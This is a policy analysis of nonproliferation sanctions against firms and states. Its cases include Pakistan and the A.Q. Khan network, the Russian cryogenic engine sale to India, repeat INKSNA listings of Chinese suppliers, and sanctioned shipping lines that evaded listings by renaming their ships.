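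The loss of influence is harder to avoid. Once a government has withdrawn its aid, it has less left to threaten with, and the other side may look for new partners. Henry Rowen, a US assistant secretary of defense, recalled that General Mirza Aslam Beg, Pakistan's army chief, warned him in January 1990 that Pakistan might be forced to share nuclear technology with Iran if it did not get adequate American support. Beg has denied seeking to give Iran nuclear help, and Khan's dealings with Iran probably began before the aid cutoff. Even so, a state that can sell dangerous technology may treat the threat of selling it as leverage.

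Advocates reply that aid gives donors influence only if they are prepared to withhold it. Congress kept looking for a condition that Washington would enforce. In March 2009, Harman's *Introductory Statement on H.R. 1463* proposed making military aid depend on access to Khan and monitoring of his activities. A House committee attached a demand for access to a bill that would triple economic aid to $1.5 billion a year, according to the Office of Rep. McCaul.

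### Control and resolve

Penalizing a state works only if its government can control the firm. Pakistan could control Khan. It removed him from his laboratory in 2001, and in January 2004 it barred its nuclear scientists from leaving the country. It had less power over his partners. The State Department's notice, also titled *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), lists only three of the 13 sanctioned people as Pakistani. The others came from Turkey, Britain, Germany, Switzerland, Malaysia and Sri Lanka, and the three companies were Turkish and South African. Pressure on Pakistan could not have closed those companies, so their own governments had to act. Some transit states, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, later tightened their export laws. If a government lacks inspectors or money, a penalty may leave it even less able to comply, and the help that Resolution 1540 encourages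 makes more sense.

The sanctioning state must also be willing to accept harm to its own interests for as long as the penalty lasts. The United States repeatedly failed to do this with Pakistan. President Carter cut off aid in April 1979 over Pakistan's secret enrichment programme, but changed course after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, reportedly told him that nonproliferation could not dictate security policy. Congress then allowed waivers and funded a six-year, $3.2 billion aid programme. The United States cut off aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, but reversed course again after the attacks of 2001.

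Pakistan's leaders thus had good reason to expect American aid to resume in the next regional crisis, whatever Khan had sold. A smaller penalty that Washington was prepared to maintain, such as withholding the F-16s until investigators had questioned Khan, might have been more credible than another general aid cutoff.

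## The case for using both, with rewards for cooperation

A government can also sanction the firm first and tell the firm's home government what to put right and by when. It then rewards the home government for acting and penalizes it only if nothing happens. In the invented case of the guidance units, Washington would list the trader, then ask the home government to revoke the trader's export licence, prosecute its owner and start inspecting cargo. If the deadline passed without action, the home state might lose arms sales or export credit. If it complied, it might get easier access to American technology.

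Supporters of this approach expect the steps to reinforce one another. Naming the firm and presenting the evidence removes the excuse Musharraf used over Khan, that nobody had shown him anything convincing. Holding the state penalty in reserve spares bystanders and lets Washington keep threatening to impose it. The reward gives the home government a reason to investigate.

American law already contains part of the sequence, giving a firm's home government a chance to act before the firm is punished. If a foreign firm knowingly helps a nuclear weapons effort, a 1994 procedure in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Proliferation Prevention* (2013) gives the President up to 180 days to press the firm's government, as the chemical and biological weapons law does for those weapons. The second 90 days are available only if that government is already acting. The President must then impose sanctions unless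 the government has taken "specific and effective actions", including appropriate penalties, to end the firm's involvement.

The punishment is a ban on selling to the US government. Rydell (1999), who helped draft the law for Senator John Glenn, recalled in *Giving Nonproliferation Norms Teeth* that Glenn wanted to "take the profits out of proliferation". The ban lasts at least a year and, unless the President waives it, ends only when the firm has stopped and promised not to resume. But under this procedure the home government faces no penalty itself for ignoring the deadline, and its only reward for meeting it is a reprieve for its firm.

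### Russian rocket engines for India

The United States came closer to using the full sequence with Russia in 1992 and 1993. Glavkosmos, a state-owned company that sold Russian space technology abroad, had agreed to supply the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) with two cryogenic rocket engines and the technology to make more. The engines burn extremely cold liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and India wanted them for the upper stage of a satellite launcher. Estimates of the contract's value range from about $120 million, in The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), to the $350 million that officials cited in 1993.

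The United States said the deal broke the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which barred transfers of technology for rockets that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Russia had not yet joined the regime. State Department spokesman Richard Boucher argued that the technology was virtually identical for launching satellites and weapons (Scherr, *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions*, 1992). The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, was less categorical. Its report *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) noted that cryogenic engines take a long time to prepare for launch, a drawback in a weapon, but that some of the technology could help a country develop long-range missiles.

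On May 11, 1992, the United States sanctioned both organizations. The State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) announced two-year bans on licensed US exports to them, imports from them and US government contracts with them. The department had told the Russian and Indian governments that it might waive the sanctions if the deal ended.

Two days later the Senate Foreign Relations Committee threatened the Russian state itself. It voted 19–0 for an amendment by Senator Joseph Biden to block economic aid to Russia if the sale went ahead, though the President could override the ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senators Put a Price on New Russian Aid* (1992). Richard Armitage, who ran the State Department's Russian aid effort, said he could live with the amendment but did not want to stop all aid "if some maverick officer ships a missile somewhere."

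Russia kept to its contract with India. By April 1993, when President Clinton met President Boris Yeltsin in Vancouver, Washington had more to offer. Russia wanted to launch foreign commercial satellites, most of which needed American export licences, and its space agency had proposed a joint space station. According to *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001), Yeltsin reportedly suggested that Russia might cancel the Indian contract if the United States made up the lost revenue. The Americans reportedly answered that the station and access to the launch market were incentive enough.

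After talks failed in June, Washington set a deadline of July 15 and threatened to sanction a wider group of Russian organizations, which would have kept Russia out of the launch market. The White House's declassified *Telcon with President Boris Yeltsin of the Russian Federation* (1993) records a June 28 call in which Clinton explained that American law left him little discretion. Yeltsin replied that Russia could not simply break an agreement the Soviet Union had signed.

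Clinton and Yeltsin met again in Tokyo on July 10. According to the White House's *Memcon with President Boris Yeltsin of Russia* (1993), Clinton said Russia had a lot to gain from space launches and joint projects. Yeltsin said there should be no sanctions between friends. He said he had dismissed his negotiators, and he proposed that both sides hold off until January. Clinton asked him to send the new team to Washington the following Monday.

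The team, led by Yuri Koptev, head of the Russian Space Agency, reached an agreement on the day of the deadline. Russia would freeze the contract and renegotiate it. It could still sell India engines, but not the know-how and equipment to make them. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993) thought the engines alone might fetch only $2 million or $3 million each.

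Russia's rewards followed in September. It could sell eight commercial launches to geostationary orbit, where most communications satellites operated, by the end of 2000. It would also receive $400 million for joint work in human space flight, and in December it accepted an invitation to join the International Space Station. Nevertheless, an official in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1993) listed Russia's new memorandum on missile exports first among the agreements. Russia joined the missile regime in August 1995, according to Zaborsky's *U.S. Missile Nonproliferation Strategy Toward the NIS and China* (1997).

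### Sanction, threat and reward

The 1992 sanction did little harm to Glavkosmos, which had no U.S. business to lose. Fourteen months later, its spokesman said the company would keep fulfilling the contract until the Russian government decided otherwise, and claimed it had already transferred about 80 percent of the technology, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*. The sanction was probably more effective as a warning, because it showed that Washington would apply its missile law to Russian organizations, which made the wider threat of June 1993 more credible.

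The reward seems to have mattered more. The Office of Technology Assessment counted access to the launch market among Russia's most important motives for accepting the missile regime's rules. Koptev told the Russian parliament that American goodwill would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). He had reason to make the deal look good, because the parliament's chairman had called the loss of the contract a "national disgrace". But his estimate may have been too low. NASA's planned purchases from Russia for 1994 to 1997 came to nearly $650 million, and by the end of 1994 a venture selling Russian launches reportedly had contracts and options worth more than $1 billion. Any home government faces the comparison Koptev made, between what the firm's sale earns and what the state stands to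 gain or lose by allowing it, and analysts can put that comparison into a numerical model.

Nobody can fully separate the effect of the reward from that of the threat, because the wider sanctions would have taken away the same launch business that the bargain opened. But the timing shows that sanctioning the company was not enough by itself. Russia's government had to overrule Glavkosmos, and it did so when its own prospects were at stake.

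The United States also had its own reasons for much of what it gave. In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted to keep the space station by only 216 to 215. A year later, with Russia as a partner, the House voted to keep it by a margin of more than a hundred. Zaborsky (2000) concluded from the wording of the launch agreements that business motives had always come first. A government with no such project to share would have to give up more to make a similar bargain.

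### What India received and built

India got more engines than it had ordered, but less technology. FlightGlobal reported in 1995 that Russia would supply seven engines for flight and two mock-ups for ground tests. An Indian minister told parliament that the sale involved no transfer of technology, but Indian space scientists said their colleagues had already obtained drawings of the engine, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. An American diplomatic source had said in 1993 that India could not complete the engines without the technology Russia was withholding.

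India accelerated work on its own cryogenic engine and used the Russian ones in the meantime. Without them, its heavy launcher could not have flown for many years, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India Russia Space Cooperation*. India eventually built its own engine, so the bargain probably delayed that capability rather than preventing it.

The sanctions also left India resentful. The Moscow Times' *How Can the West Stop India Turning to Moscow* (2025) cites the penalty on ISRO as one reason India still resists unilateral American sanctions, including those on Russia.

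### Do rewards invite more offences?

Rewarding a state for stopping a dangerous sale may give it a reason to arrange another. Yeltsin's request for compensation suggests this risk. Zaborsky, an export-control researcher at the University of Georgia, found that countries were increasingly asking for side-payments before they would join the missile regime. Ukrainian officials made clear that they would market their services elsewhere, regardless of customers' proliferation records, unless they got more space cooperation with the United States.

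Critics can also point to Russia's later conduct. In 1996, less than a year after joining the regime, it reportedly sent Armenia eight Scud launchers and 24 missiles. Russia also faced allegations of missile-related transfers to Iraq and Iran. *Clinton Vetoes Sanctions Bill; Sets, Imposes New Sanctions on Russia* (Diamond 1998) reports that in July 1998 the United States sanctioned Glavkosmos again, along with six other Russian organizations, for transfers to Iran and other countries.

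Defenders can answer that the United States was buying hardware and services over several years, so Russia had continuing income to lose. At Logsdon and Millar's December 2000 workshop, most of the specialists thought space cooperation had improved the Russian space industry's behaviour. One observed that hardly any of the main Russian contractors on the station had been publicly accused of serious export violations. The Russian Space Agency had set up an export control department, and its internal commission had rejected a proposed contract with Taiwan. This evidence suggests that cooperation helped, but American partners may have chosen the more careful companies to begin with.

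A sceptic at the workshop objected that the cooperation could involve only a small part of Russia's rocket community. Energia and Khrunichev had the biggest stakes in the station among Russian companies. An institute with nothing to sell to NASA had no new reason to turn down an Iranian order. A reward therefore has to reach the enterprises most likely to make the next sale, or persuade their government to restrain them. Washington still uses such rewards, and in 2026 it gave export privileges to the United Arab Emirates.

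### Threats that nobody carries out

Washington's retreats over Pakistan included five presidential waivers between 1982 and 1990, by Rydell's count. Washington also retreated over Russia in March 1997, when the Clinton administration certified that Russia met the nonproliferation conditions for American aid, despite the questions about Iran and Armenia. A home government that sees such retreats will take the next warning less seriously. Russia's reward, membership of the missile regime, also weakened the threat, because it exempted Russia from most of the sanctions that American law required for trade in missile technology.

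Officials may also stop at the first step because it is easy. In June 1998 Clinton vetoed a bill that would have made sanctions automatic for those who helped Iran's missile programme, arguing that it would punish indiscriminately and damage cooperation with Russia. Three weeks later, hoping to prevent Congress from overriding the veto, the White House announced the measures against Glavkosmos and the six others. The House postponed its vote. Both options targeted suppliers, but the episode shows how sanctioning a few named organizations can reduce pressure for stronger action.

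The same episode also shows, however, that a threat can produce results without anyone carrying it out. Diamond pointed out that Russia issued each of its new export-control decrees in the first half of 1998 just before Congress was due to act on the bill. Moscow apparently took the threat seriously while the outcome was undecided, and on the day of the White House announcement it named nine organizations that it would investigate. Still, decrees and investigations are weaker evidence of reform than prosecutions.

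Fixed deadlines might make escalation more credible. In 1993 Clinton could tell Yeltsin that the law left him no choice, which is useful in a negotiation. But deadlines also reduce flexibility. Carnegie Endowment (1998) described a dispute between Congress and the administration over whether sanctions should be mandatory, and so more predictable, or left to the executive and its foreign policy concerns. The 1994 nuclear law falls between the two, setting a deadline but allowing an extension and a later waiver. Congress could set a similar timetable for state penalties.

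Penalizing a state can also undo the cooperation that rewards have encouraged. One participant in the 2000 workshop warned that cutting station funds over the conduct of unrelated Russian companies would push cooperative companies toward India or China.

### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether sanctioned firms usually stop. If they do, governments will seldom need the later steps. Glavkosmos did not stop in 1992, but it had far less to lose in the United States than ZTE did. Even when a firm stops, the trade may continue if others can replace it, and then the home government's export controls matter more than what happens to one company. Banks could make replacement harder by refusing to serve the new firms too, provided they can recognize them and have enough American business to protect.

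Whether outsiders can tell the firm from the state also matters, because company sanctions are easiest to justify when the firm acted on its own, and state penalties when the government directed or tolerated the sale. Glavkosmos belonged to the Russian state, yet it publicly disputed the authority of the officials who had given up its contract.

The three approaches differ most in how they expect governments to respond. Sanctioning companies depends on home governments at least not rescuing their firms, while penalizing the state depends on it giving way under pressure. The combined approach assumes that a government will respond to both threats and rewards, and will not demand a new payment for each sale it stops. In practice, responses have varied. Russia gave up the technology transfer when offered a better deal, China sought relief for ZTE, and Pakistan shielded Khan from foreign investigators.

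## Do sanctioned companies stop?

Some sanctioned companies stop, chiefly those with American business to lose. Others have kept supplying weapons programmes through a decade or more of penalties. The longest series of cases comes from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act (INKSNA), which Congress passed in 2000 to cover only Iran and later extended to Syria and North Korea. The record is hard to interpret because the US government publishes the names of the firms it penalizes but rarely says what they shipped or when.

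### From a suspect shipment to a penalty

A case begins when American officials obtain credible information that someone abroad has sent sensitive goods to Iran, North Korea or Syria, or acquired such goods from them. Most of these goods appear on international control lists. But the U.S. Department of State can also act on goods that fall just below the lists' technical limits, or on anything else it decides could materially help a missile programme or efforts to build weapons of mass destruction.

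INKSNA requires the department to send two congressional committees a report every six months naming everyone it has such information about. Only after reporting them may it penalize them, or explain to the committees why it has not. At the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing *The Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2015), Thomas Melito of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called this sequence unusual. Under other sanctions programmes, the State Department or Treasury can act as soon as it reaches a decision.

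The department handles cases in yearly batches, based on the calendar year in which it first learned of the transfers. Several agencies review every case, and the intelligence agencies decide whether the government can publish the names. Diplomats may meanwhile raise a case with the supplier's government. The Deputy Secretary of State makes the final decision.

This process takes far longer than the law allows. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2015) found that the department had delivered six reports since 2006, although it was required to deliver 18. The December 2014 report led to sanctions against 23 people and companies, three to four years after officials had learned of the transfers in 2011. Representative Ileana Ros-Lehtinen told the hearing that the report had sat on the Deputy Secretary's desk for more than a year. One difficult case could delay a whole batch, including cases that officials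 had finished long before. GAO thought the department should release each case when it was ready.

State Department officials answered that yearly batches avoid confusion when the control lists change. They also said they used the time to press other governments to prevent further transfers, and that threatening a sanction could do as much good as imposing one. That is plausible, since it resembles the grace period that other American laws give a home government. But the officials' evidence was classified, and Melito doubted that a threat stays credible when it takes years to carry out. According to the Washington Examiner's *Kerry shirks duties, aids Iran, lawmaker charges*, Representative Ed Royce, who chaired the full committee, wrote that sanctions had come on average 28 months after the reporting period ended, and that the delay amounted to sanctions relief.

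The department's reports later became somewhat more timely. GAO's *Iran Sanctions* (2017) noted that the March 2017 report still covered 2014. By 2019, the delay between the end of a reporting year and its report had fallen to 18 to 20 months. GAO still closed its recommendation as "not implemented" because the department had no plans to report every six months.

A sanctioned firm only loses access to American government contracts, aid, arms and export licences for two years. It may still sell ordinary products to American customers and buy anything that doesn't need a licence. A Chinese metals dealer whose customers are in Iran probably does none of the things the penalty forbids.

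The listing can still hurt a firm by damaging its reputation. *Exploring the Changing Role of Chinese Entities in WMD Proliferation* (Salisbury and Jones, 2016) points out that large international companies, such as banks, may avoid a listed firm even when they could legally deal with it. But this will change the firm's behaviour only if it wants to do business with such companies.

### Three arms exporters

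China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation (CPMIEC) markets missiles abroad for other Chinese state firms. The United States sanctioned it in June 1991 for supplying missile technology to Pakistan and waived the penalty nine months later. In November 1992 China delivered 34 M-11 ballistic missiles to Pakistan, according to the Congressional Research Service report *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2015). Testimony published by Iran Watch identifies CPMIEC as the seller. The United States sanctioned the company again in August 1993, this time along with China's aerospace ministry, and waived that penalty in November 1994.

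The United States sanctioned CPMIEC again in May 2002 and had imposed six more penalties by April 2007, mostly over Iran. One of them, in July 2003, had no end date. Another, in June 2006, was a blocking order for selling controlled goods to the Iranian organization responsible for solid-fuelled missiles. The Wisconsin Project and the *Wall Street Journal* reported around the end of 2009 that, despite this order, units of CPMIEC had kept shipping products to American firms or through American ports. CPMIEC received another penalty, under INKSNA, in February 2013, its ninth in 22 years.

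Salisbury and Jones list CPMIEC among the firms that sanctions may have failed to deter, but add that sanctions could still have disrupted its business or raised its costs. They also cite an American allegation that one CPMIEC official personally arranged a sale of missile guidance parts to Iran. If that is true, the company's lack of control over its own staff was part of the problem.

Changgwang Sinyong, a North Korean arms exporter later known as KOMID, was the seller in two cases from the earlier discussion of Pakistan. The United States penalized it in March 2003 for supplying missile technology to Khan's laboratory, and in July 2003 for the Scuds that went to Yemen. The second penalty does not prove that the company made a new sale after the first. But Kan records that in March 2013 the United States blocked two KOMID officials in the Chinese port of Dalian, so the company apparently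 still had people working abroad a decade later. North Korea hardly traded with the United States, so the company had almost nothing to lose from an American penalty.

China North Industries Corporation, or Norinco, had more at stake because this state-owned arms maker also sold civilian goods to Americans. In May 2003 the United States penalized it for supplying missile technology to Iran, and in June added a penalty under the Iran act. In September the United States imposed a heavier penalty for a substantial contribution to missile development in a country that officials did not name. That penalty banned imports of Norinco's products for two years. Four more penalties under the Iran act followed between April 2004 and December 2005. Kan's list, which runs to the end of 2014, shows no later penalties for Norinco.

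The September 2003 penalty nearly became a penalty on the Chinese state. Under the Helms Amendment, the "person" punished by missile sanctions can include all Chinese government activity in missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft. By one estimate, the import ban could have blocked $12 billion in goods from companies other than Norinco. The Bush administration waived this part of the ban, first temporarily and then, in March 2007, permanently, though the sanctions did block exports of American satellites to China. Kan noted that the administration could not cite any new Chinese cooperation on nonproliferation in return for the waivers.

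Norinco officials said sanctions had cost the company $200 million by 2006. By that year Chinese defence companies were seeking American training in export controls, and Norinco set up an internal compliance programme to check its goods and customers before a sale. In 2007 it told American diplomats that it was forgoing sales to Iran. According to a US embassy cable that Salisbury and Jones cite, an employee in charge of those sales was angry about losing bonuses and made so much trouble that senior managers had to step in. By 2009, two years after the sanctions ended, Norinco was selling solar garden lanterns and other goods to Americans, worth almost $70 million a year in total.

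Much of this evidence comes from Norinco, which had an incentive to appear reformed. The embassy cable is more persuasive than Norinco's public statements, because a quarrel over lost bonuses suggests that the company was turning down business. Yet in July 2011 Norinco, CPMIEC and a third Chinese company tried to sell $200 million of arms to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, despite UN sanctions. Norinco may have given up missile sales to Iran while still pursuing other forbidden sales.

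### Counting the firms that return

Kan's report ends with a table of American proliferation penalties on Chinese companies and individuals from 1991 to 2014. The entries under the Iran act and its successor INKSNA are the easiest to compare, because the law and the punishment changed little. They comprise 74 listings on 17 dates between June 2001 and December 2014. Merging aliases leaves 32 distinct names. Thirteen of these appear more than once and account for 55 of the 74 listings.

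| Name | Times listed | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zibo Chemet Equipment | 10 | May 2002 | December 2011 |
| Dalian Sunny Industries (LIMMT) | 7 | September 2004 | December 2014 |
| CPMIEC | 5 | May 2002 | February 2013 |
| Norinco | 5 | June 2003 | December 2005 |
| Li Fangwei (Karl Lee) | 5 | July 2010 | December 2014 |
| Wha Cheong Tai | 4 | May 2002 | December 2014 |
| China Aero-Technology Import/Export | 4 | May 2002 | December 2006 |
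| Q.C. Chen | 4 | January 2002 | December 2004 |
| Liyang Chemical Equipment | 3 | January 2002 | June 2003 |
| China Machinery and Electric Equipment | 2 | January 2002 | May 2002 |
| Beijing Institute of Opto-Electronic Technology | 2 | April 2004 | September 2004 |
| Oriental Scientific Instruments | 2 | April 2004 | September 2004 |
| China Great Wall Industry | 2 | September 2004 | December 2004 |

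Because of the State Department's delays, a second listing may concern a shipment that left before the first penalty. The Beijing institute and Oriental Scientific Instruments, for example, each received both listings within six months. Counting only names that reappear more than two years after their first listing reduces the 13 to eight, a quarter of the total. Even two years is shorter than the delay GAO found for the 2011 cases.

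Renaming causes the opposite error, because a firm that returns under a name nobody recognizes is counted as a first offender. Zibo Chemet tops the list only because officials connected it with Zibo Chemical Equipment Plant, Chemet Global and South Industries Science and Technology Trading. Had they missed the connection, the table would show several minor offenders instead. Nobody knows how many such links officials have missed, including among the front companies of dealers such as Li Fangwei.

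Surveillance can make the repeat rate look too high. Once a firm is listed, intelligence analysts know its name, managers and usual customers, so they are more likely to notice its next shipment than an unlisted firm's. A firm with five listings may trade no more than a firm that nobody is watching.

The number of penalties also depends on who is in office. John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official from May 2001 to July 2005, favoured sanctions and brought in staff who agreed with him. Forty of the 74 listings date from those four years. Salisbury and Jones argue that the figures mostly reflect American politics and bureaucracy, but they still find the types of firm listed informative. A drop in listings after 2005 could mean that Chinese firms behaved better, or that Bolton's successors preferred other tools.

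Other counts give different rates. Kan judged that about half of the Chinese entities sanctioned under several laws during George W. Bush's presidency had been sanctioned repeatedly. At the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing, Representative Ted Deutch said that 17 of 82 parties penalized under INKSNA worldwide, about one in five, had been penalized more than once. His figure is lower partly because it leaves out penalties before 2006.

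These counts don't show what the firms would have done without a penalty. The 19 Chinese suppliers whose names appear only once may have stopped because of the sanction, but they may also have closed, changed their names, sold to Iran only once, or sold again without being detected. The figures do show that an INKSNA listing doesn't reliably end a supplier's trade.

### Why Chinese state firms withdrew

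State-owned companies made most of China's controversial weapons sales in the 1980s and 1990s. Salisbury and Jones sorted the American penalties from 1990 to 2014 by type of owner and found that those on state-owned firms declined from 2002 and had almost stopped by 2009. They found no such improvement among private firms, although Li Fangwei alone accounted for many of the later private cases. In May 2015 Thomas Countryman, a US assistant secretary of state, told a Senate committee that Chinese state enterprises were "out of the business" of supplying North Korea and Iran, and that a high-tech private sector had taken their place.

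Part of the shift came largely from changes in China's export rules and economy rather than from anyone's conduct. Until 2002 China let only certain state firms export military and sensitive goods, so state firms dominated the record. The number of private industrial companies grew from 10,700 in 1998 to 272,300 in 2010, and many of them made goods with both civilian and military uses. An Iranian buyer who once needed a state arms exporter could now get many parts from a private factory.

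The state firms also changed. Salisbury and Jones credit American sanctions, China's new export laws, and the firms' wish for foreign business and a better reputation. Representatives of several state firms said sanctions had first prompted their interest in compliance programmes. The legal reform of 2002 replaced informal instructions with published rules, and the Communist Party, which appoints the heads of the large state firms, could tell them to take the rules seriously. But managers had little reason to fear the courts. Salisbury and Jones found only five publicly reported enforcement cases, two in 2004 and three between 2006 and 2008.

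Comparing Norinco with CPMIEC helps separate these causes. Both were Chinese state companies subject to the 2002 rules, and Washington penalized them repeatedly. Norinco dropped off the list after 2005, while CPMIEC received penalties in 2006, 2007 and 2013. Neither the rules nor sanctions alone can explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that Norinco had a large civilian trade with Americans, while CPMIEC's main business was missiles.

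China Great Wall Industry Corporation fits the same pattern. It needed American export licences to launch satellites with American parts. It set up a compliance programme, the United States lifted a blocking order against it in June 2008, and it does not reappear in Kan's table. Three companies are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that sanctions worked by threatening trade that each company valued more than its sales to Iran. Without sanctions, commercial interest would have given Norinco no reason to choose between the two.

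The withdrawal was also incomplete. According to Iran Watch, the state-owned exporter Wuhan Sanjiang shipped six heavy vehicles to North Korea in 2011, and the North Koreans turned them into missile launchers. Treasury sanctioned Wuhan Sanjiang in 2017 for selling more than $1 million of navigation equipment and sensors to an Iranian military electronics company. In February 2020 the State Department added an INKSNA penalty for supporting Iran's missile programme. Countryman's statement was therefore too sweeping, though state firms seem to have stopped supplying Iran and North Korea with complete missile systems.

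### Doubtful cases

Sanctions can also be credited with stopping a firm that would have stopped without them. In December 2005 the United States penalized two Indian chemical companies, Sabero Organics Gujarat and Sandhya Organics, under the Iran act. A State Department spokesman cited credible information but would not say what the companies had done. Lewis (2006), in *Curious Sanctions*, asked them. Sandhya said it had sold Iran 1.5 tonnes of phosphorus oxychloride, and Sabero said it had sold 112 tonnes of trimethyl phosphite.

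Both substances can be used to make chemical weapons, but industry also uses them in large quantities for products such as pesticides and plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention puts them in its least restrictive category and lets member states trade them with one another. India and Iran were both members, and the Indian government said that the companies had broken no Indian or international rule. The Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on such chemicals, listed both substances, but India did not belong to it. The American law refers to that list but also allows penalties for unlisted goods that could materially help a weapons programme.

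The United States may still have had good grounds for concern. Sabero's customer was an Iranian company that exile groups had accused of being a front for a biological weapons programme. But Sabero's head, an American citizen, Mohit Chuganee, told Indian newspapers that he had already consulted the Indian government, refused the customer's next order and ended the relationship. Lewis stressed that this was only one side of the story. If Chuganee's account is true, the United States punished a company that had already done what the sanction was meant to achieve. Lewis also feared that Indian officials would be less willing to discourage such sales quietly if the company was sanctioned anyway.

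The case shows another weakness in counting repeat offenders. If Sabero never appeared on the list again, anyone relying on the count would credit the sanction with stopping a trade that had already ended. Outsiders can correct such errors only if they know what a firm shipped and when, and in this case they learned that from the companies.

American practice has changed little since. The State Department's January 2026 determination against six parties imposes the same restrictions that FreightWaves listed for the March 2017 round. The notice describes in general terms which transfers the law covers, but does not link any of the six parties to a shipment, date or buyer.

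The United States also uses heavier measures against the same kind of supplier. According to Shalal, the Trump administration intended the September 2026 sanctions on Iran's suppliers to help isolate Iran economically and push it into peace talks over the war that began in February. Officials with that aim may care more about interrupting supplies now than about whether a Hong Kong trading company eventually reforms.

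Futech, the only Chinese company in the January notice, does not appear in Kan's table. It could be a new supplier or an older one under a new name, and the notice doesn't show which.

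## Can a listed company carry on under another name?

A listed company can often carry on under another name, and in the best-documented cases the change took weeks or months. A sanctions list identifies a firm by details such as its name, address and known aliases. The owners can register a new firm and keep the same staff, ships and customers, while the details on the list go out of date. Most of the evidence comes from shipping, because a ship is hard to hide and international registers record who owns it.

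### How the Security Council lists a firm

The Security Council can name a firm in a resolution or leave the decision to a committee of all fifteen Council members. The committee for North Korea considers written proposals, which any UN member state may submit. Under the rules in the United Nations' *Sanctions List Materials*, a proposal must set out specific findings, the supporting evidence and any connection to a party already on the list. It should also include details that help a bank or customs officer recognize the firm, such as former names, subsidiaries, managers, tax numbers and bank accounts.

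The proposal passes if no committee member objects within five working days, or within as few as two in an urgent case. According to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018), a member that wants more time can place a hold on the proposal, normally for up to six months, with up to three more in extraordinary circumstances. Any of the fifteen members can also block the proposal, because the committee decides by consensus. The United Nations' *2653 Committee Guidelines* (2023), written for the committee on Haiti, allow the chair to refer a deadlocked matter to the Council, but a permanent member could veto the listing there.

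After approval, the UN Secretariat updates the published list and each state must freeze the firm's assets under its own laws, which adds further delay. The UN Panel of Experts, a group of eight specialists, investigated violations for the North Korea committee. Its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2015) found that listed firms exploited the time between a UN decision and national enforcement, and adopted new aliases in advance.

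By the end of 2017 the Council had put 42 organizations on the North Korea list through its own resolutions, while the committee had added only 12. Most of those resolutions followed a nuclear test or missile launch. Members apparently found it easier to agree after such an event than to agree on the evidence against a single firm. The list reached 80 individuals and 75 organizations in 2018, and the totals were the same after an update in March 2024.

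### Iran's state shipping line

In September 2008 the US Treasury imposed blocking sanctions on the Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines (IRISL) and its 123 ships. It accused IRISL of carrying military cargo to Iran and helping the country get around UN sanctions. By March 2010 IRISL had renamed at least 80 of the ships, according to Iran Watch, a website run by the Wisconsin Project. Forty of them had "Iran" in their old names, and none kept it. The *Iran Dolphin*, for example, became the *Alameda*.

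IRISL also transferred ships, on paper, to new companies in places where it already had operations, mainly Malta, Germany and Hong Kong. Fourteen of the new owners shared the office of IRISL's Maltese branch, in an apartment building in Sliema. A Tehran company that seemed to handle only renamed IRISL ships took over management of more than half of the sanctioned fleet.

By 2010 the *Iran Yasooj* had been renamed the *Simber*, and its registered owner was Dorking Shipping, one of a group of Isle of Man companies named after places in Surrey, England. A Treasury chart, *IRISL Moves from the Isle of Man to Panama*, traces the group's ships to new front companies in Panama. By July 2012 the ship was called the *Pardis*, had another owner and was flying its fourth flag, Tanzania's.

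The Treasury official in charge of the list had promised to update it within two weeks of learning about a new name, but by March 2010 Treasury had added none of the new names. A bank that checked only ships' names could therefore have cleared nearly two-thirds of the fleet.

The new names did not protect IRISL from all the effects of sanctions. In a second survey, in July 2012, Iran Watch described the company as struggling to stay in business. None of its blacklisted ships still flew the Maltese flag, and Bolivia, which had briefly accepted some of them, had removed them from its register. Sierra Leone revoked the flag of one tanker, the *Amin*, which then called at a Syrian port without a flag. Sanctions had also ended IRISL's joint venture with an Indian shipping company.

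IRISL still ran regular services across Europe in 2010, two years after the United States listed it. European ports closed to it only after the European Union imposed its own sanctions. About twenty of the blacklisted ships continued to fly the Hong Kong flag, and IRISL still served the Middle East, East Africa and Asia. The sanctions raised its costs and cut it off from a major market, but its fleet kept operating.

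### Ocean Maritime Management

In July 2013 Panama detained a North Korean ship, the *Chong Chon Gang*, carrying hidden arms from Cuba. Ocean Maritime Management (OMM), the largest shipping enterprise of North Korea's transport ministry, had helped arrange the voyage. The United Nations announced OMM's listing on July 28, 2014, in *Security Council Committee Designates Entity Subject to Measures Imposed by Resolution 1718* (2014).

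The panel counted 14 active ships under OMM's control on that day. By December, 13 of them had new names, new registered owners and new managers. Each new owner held one ship and took its name from the ship's new name. Officials at North Korea's embassy in London reported the changes to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The fourteenth ship, the *Mu Du Bong*, had run aground on a reef off Mexico two weeks before the listing.

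The panel also published the dates when the replacement companies were created, so readers can compare that timing with the UN's pace in the same case.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2013 | Panama detains the *Chong Chon Gang* |
| April 30, 2014 | North Korea registers Haejin Ship Management, later the manager of five of the ships |
| June 12 to July 2, 2014 | It registers two more management companies and the first three of the 13 new owners |
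| July 28, 2014 | The UN committee lists OMM |
| July 30 to September 10, 2014 | North Korea registers the other ten owners |
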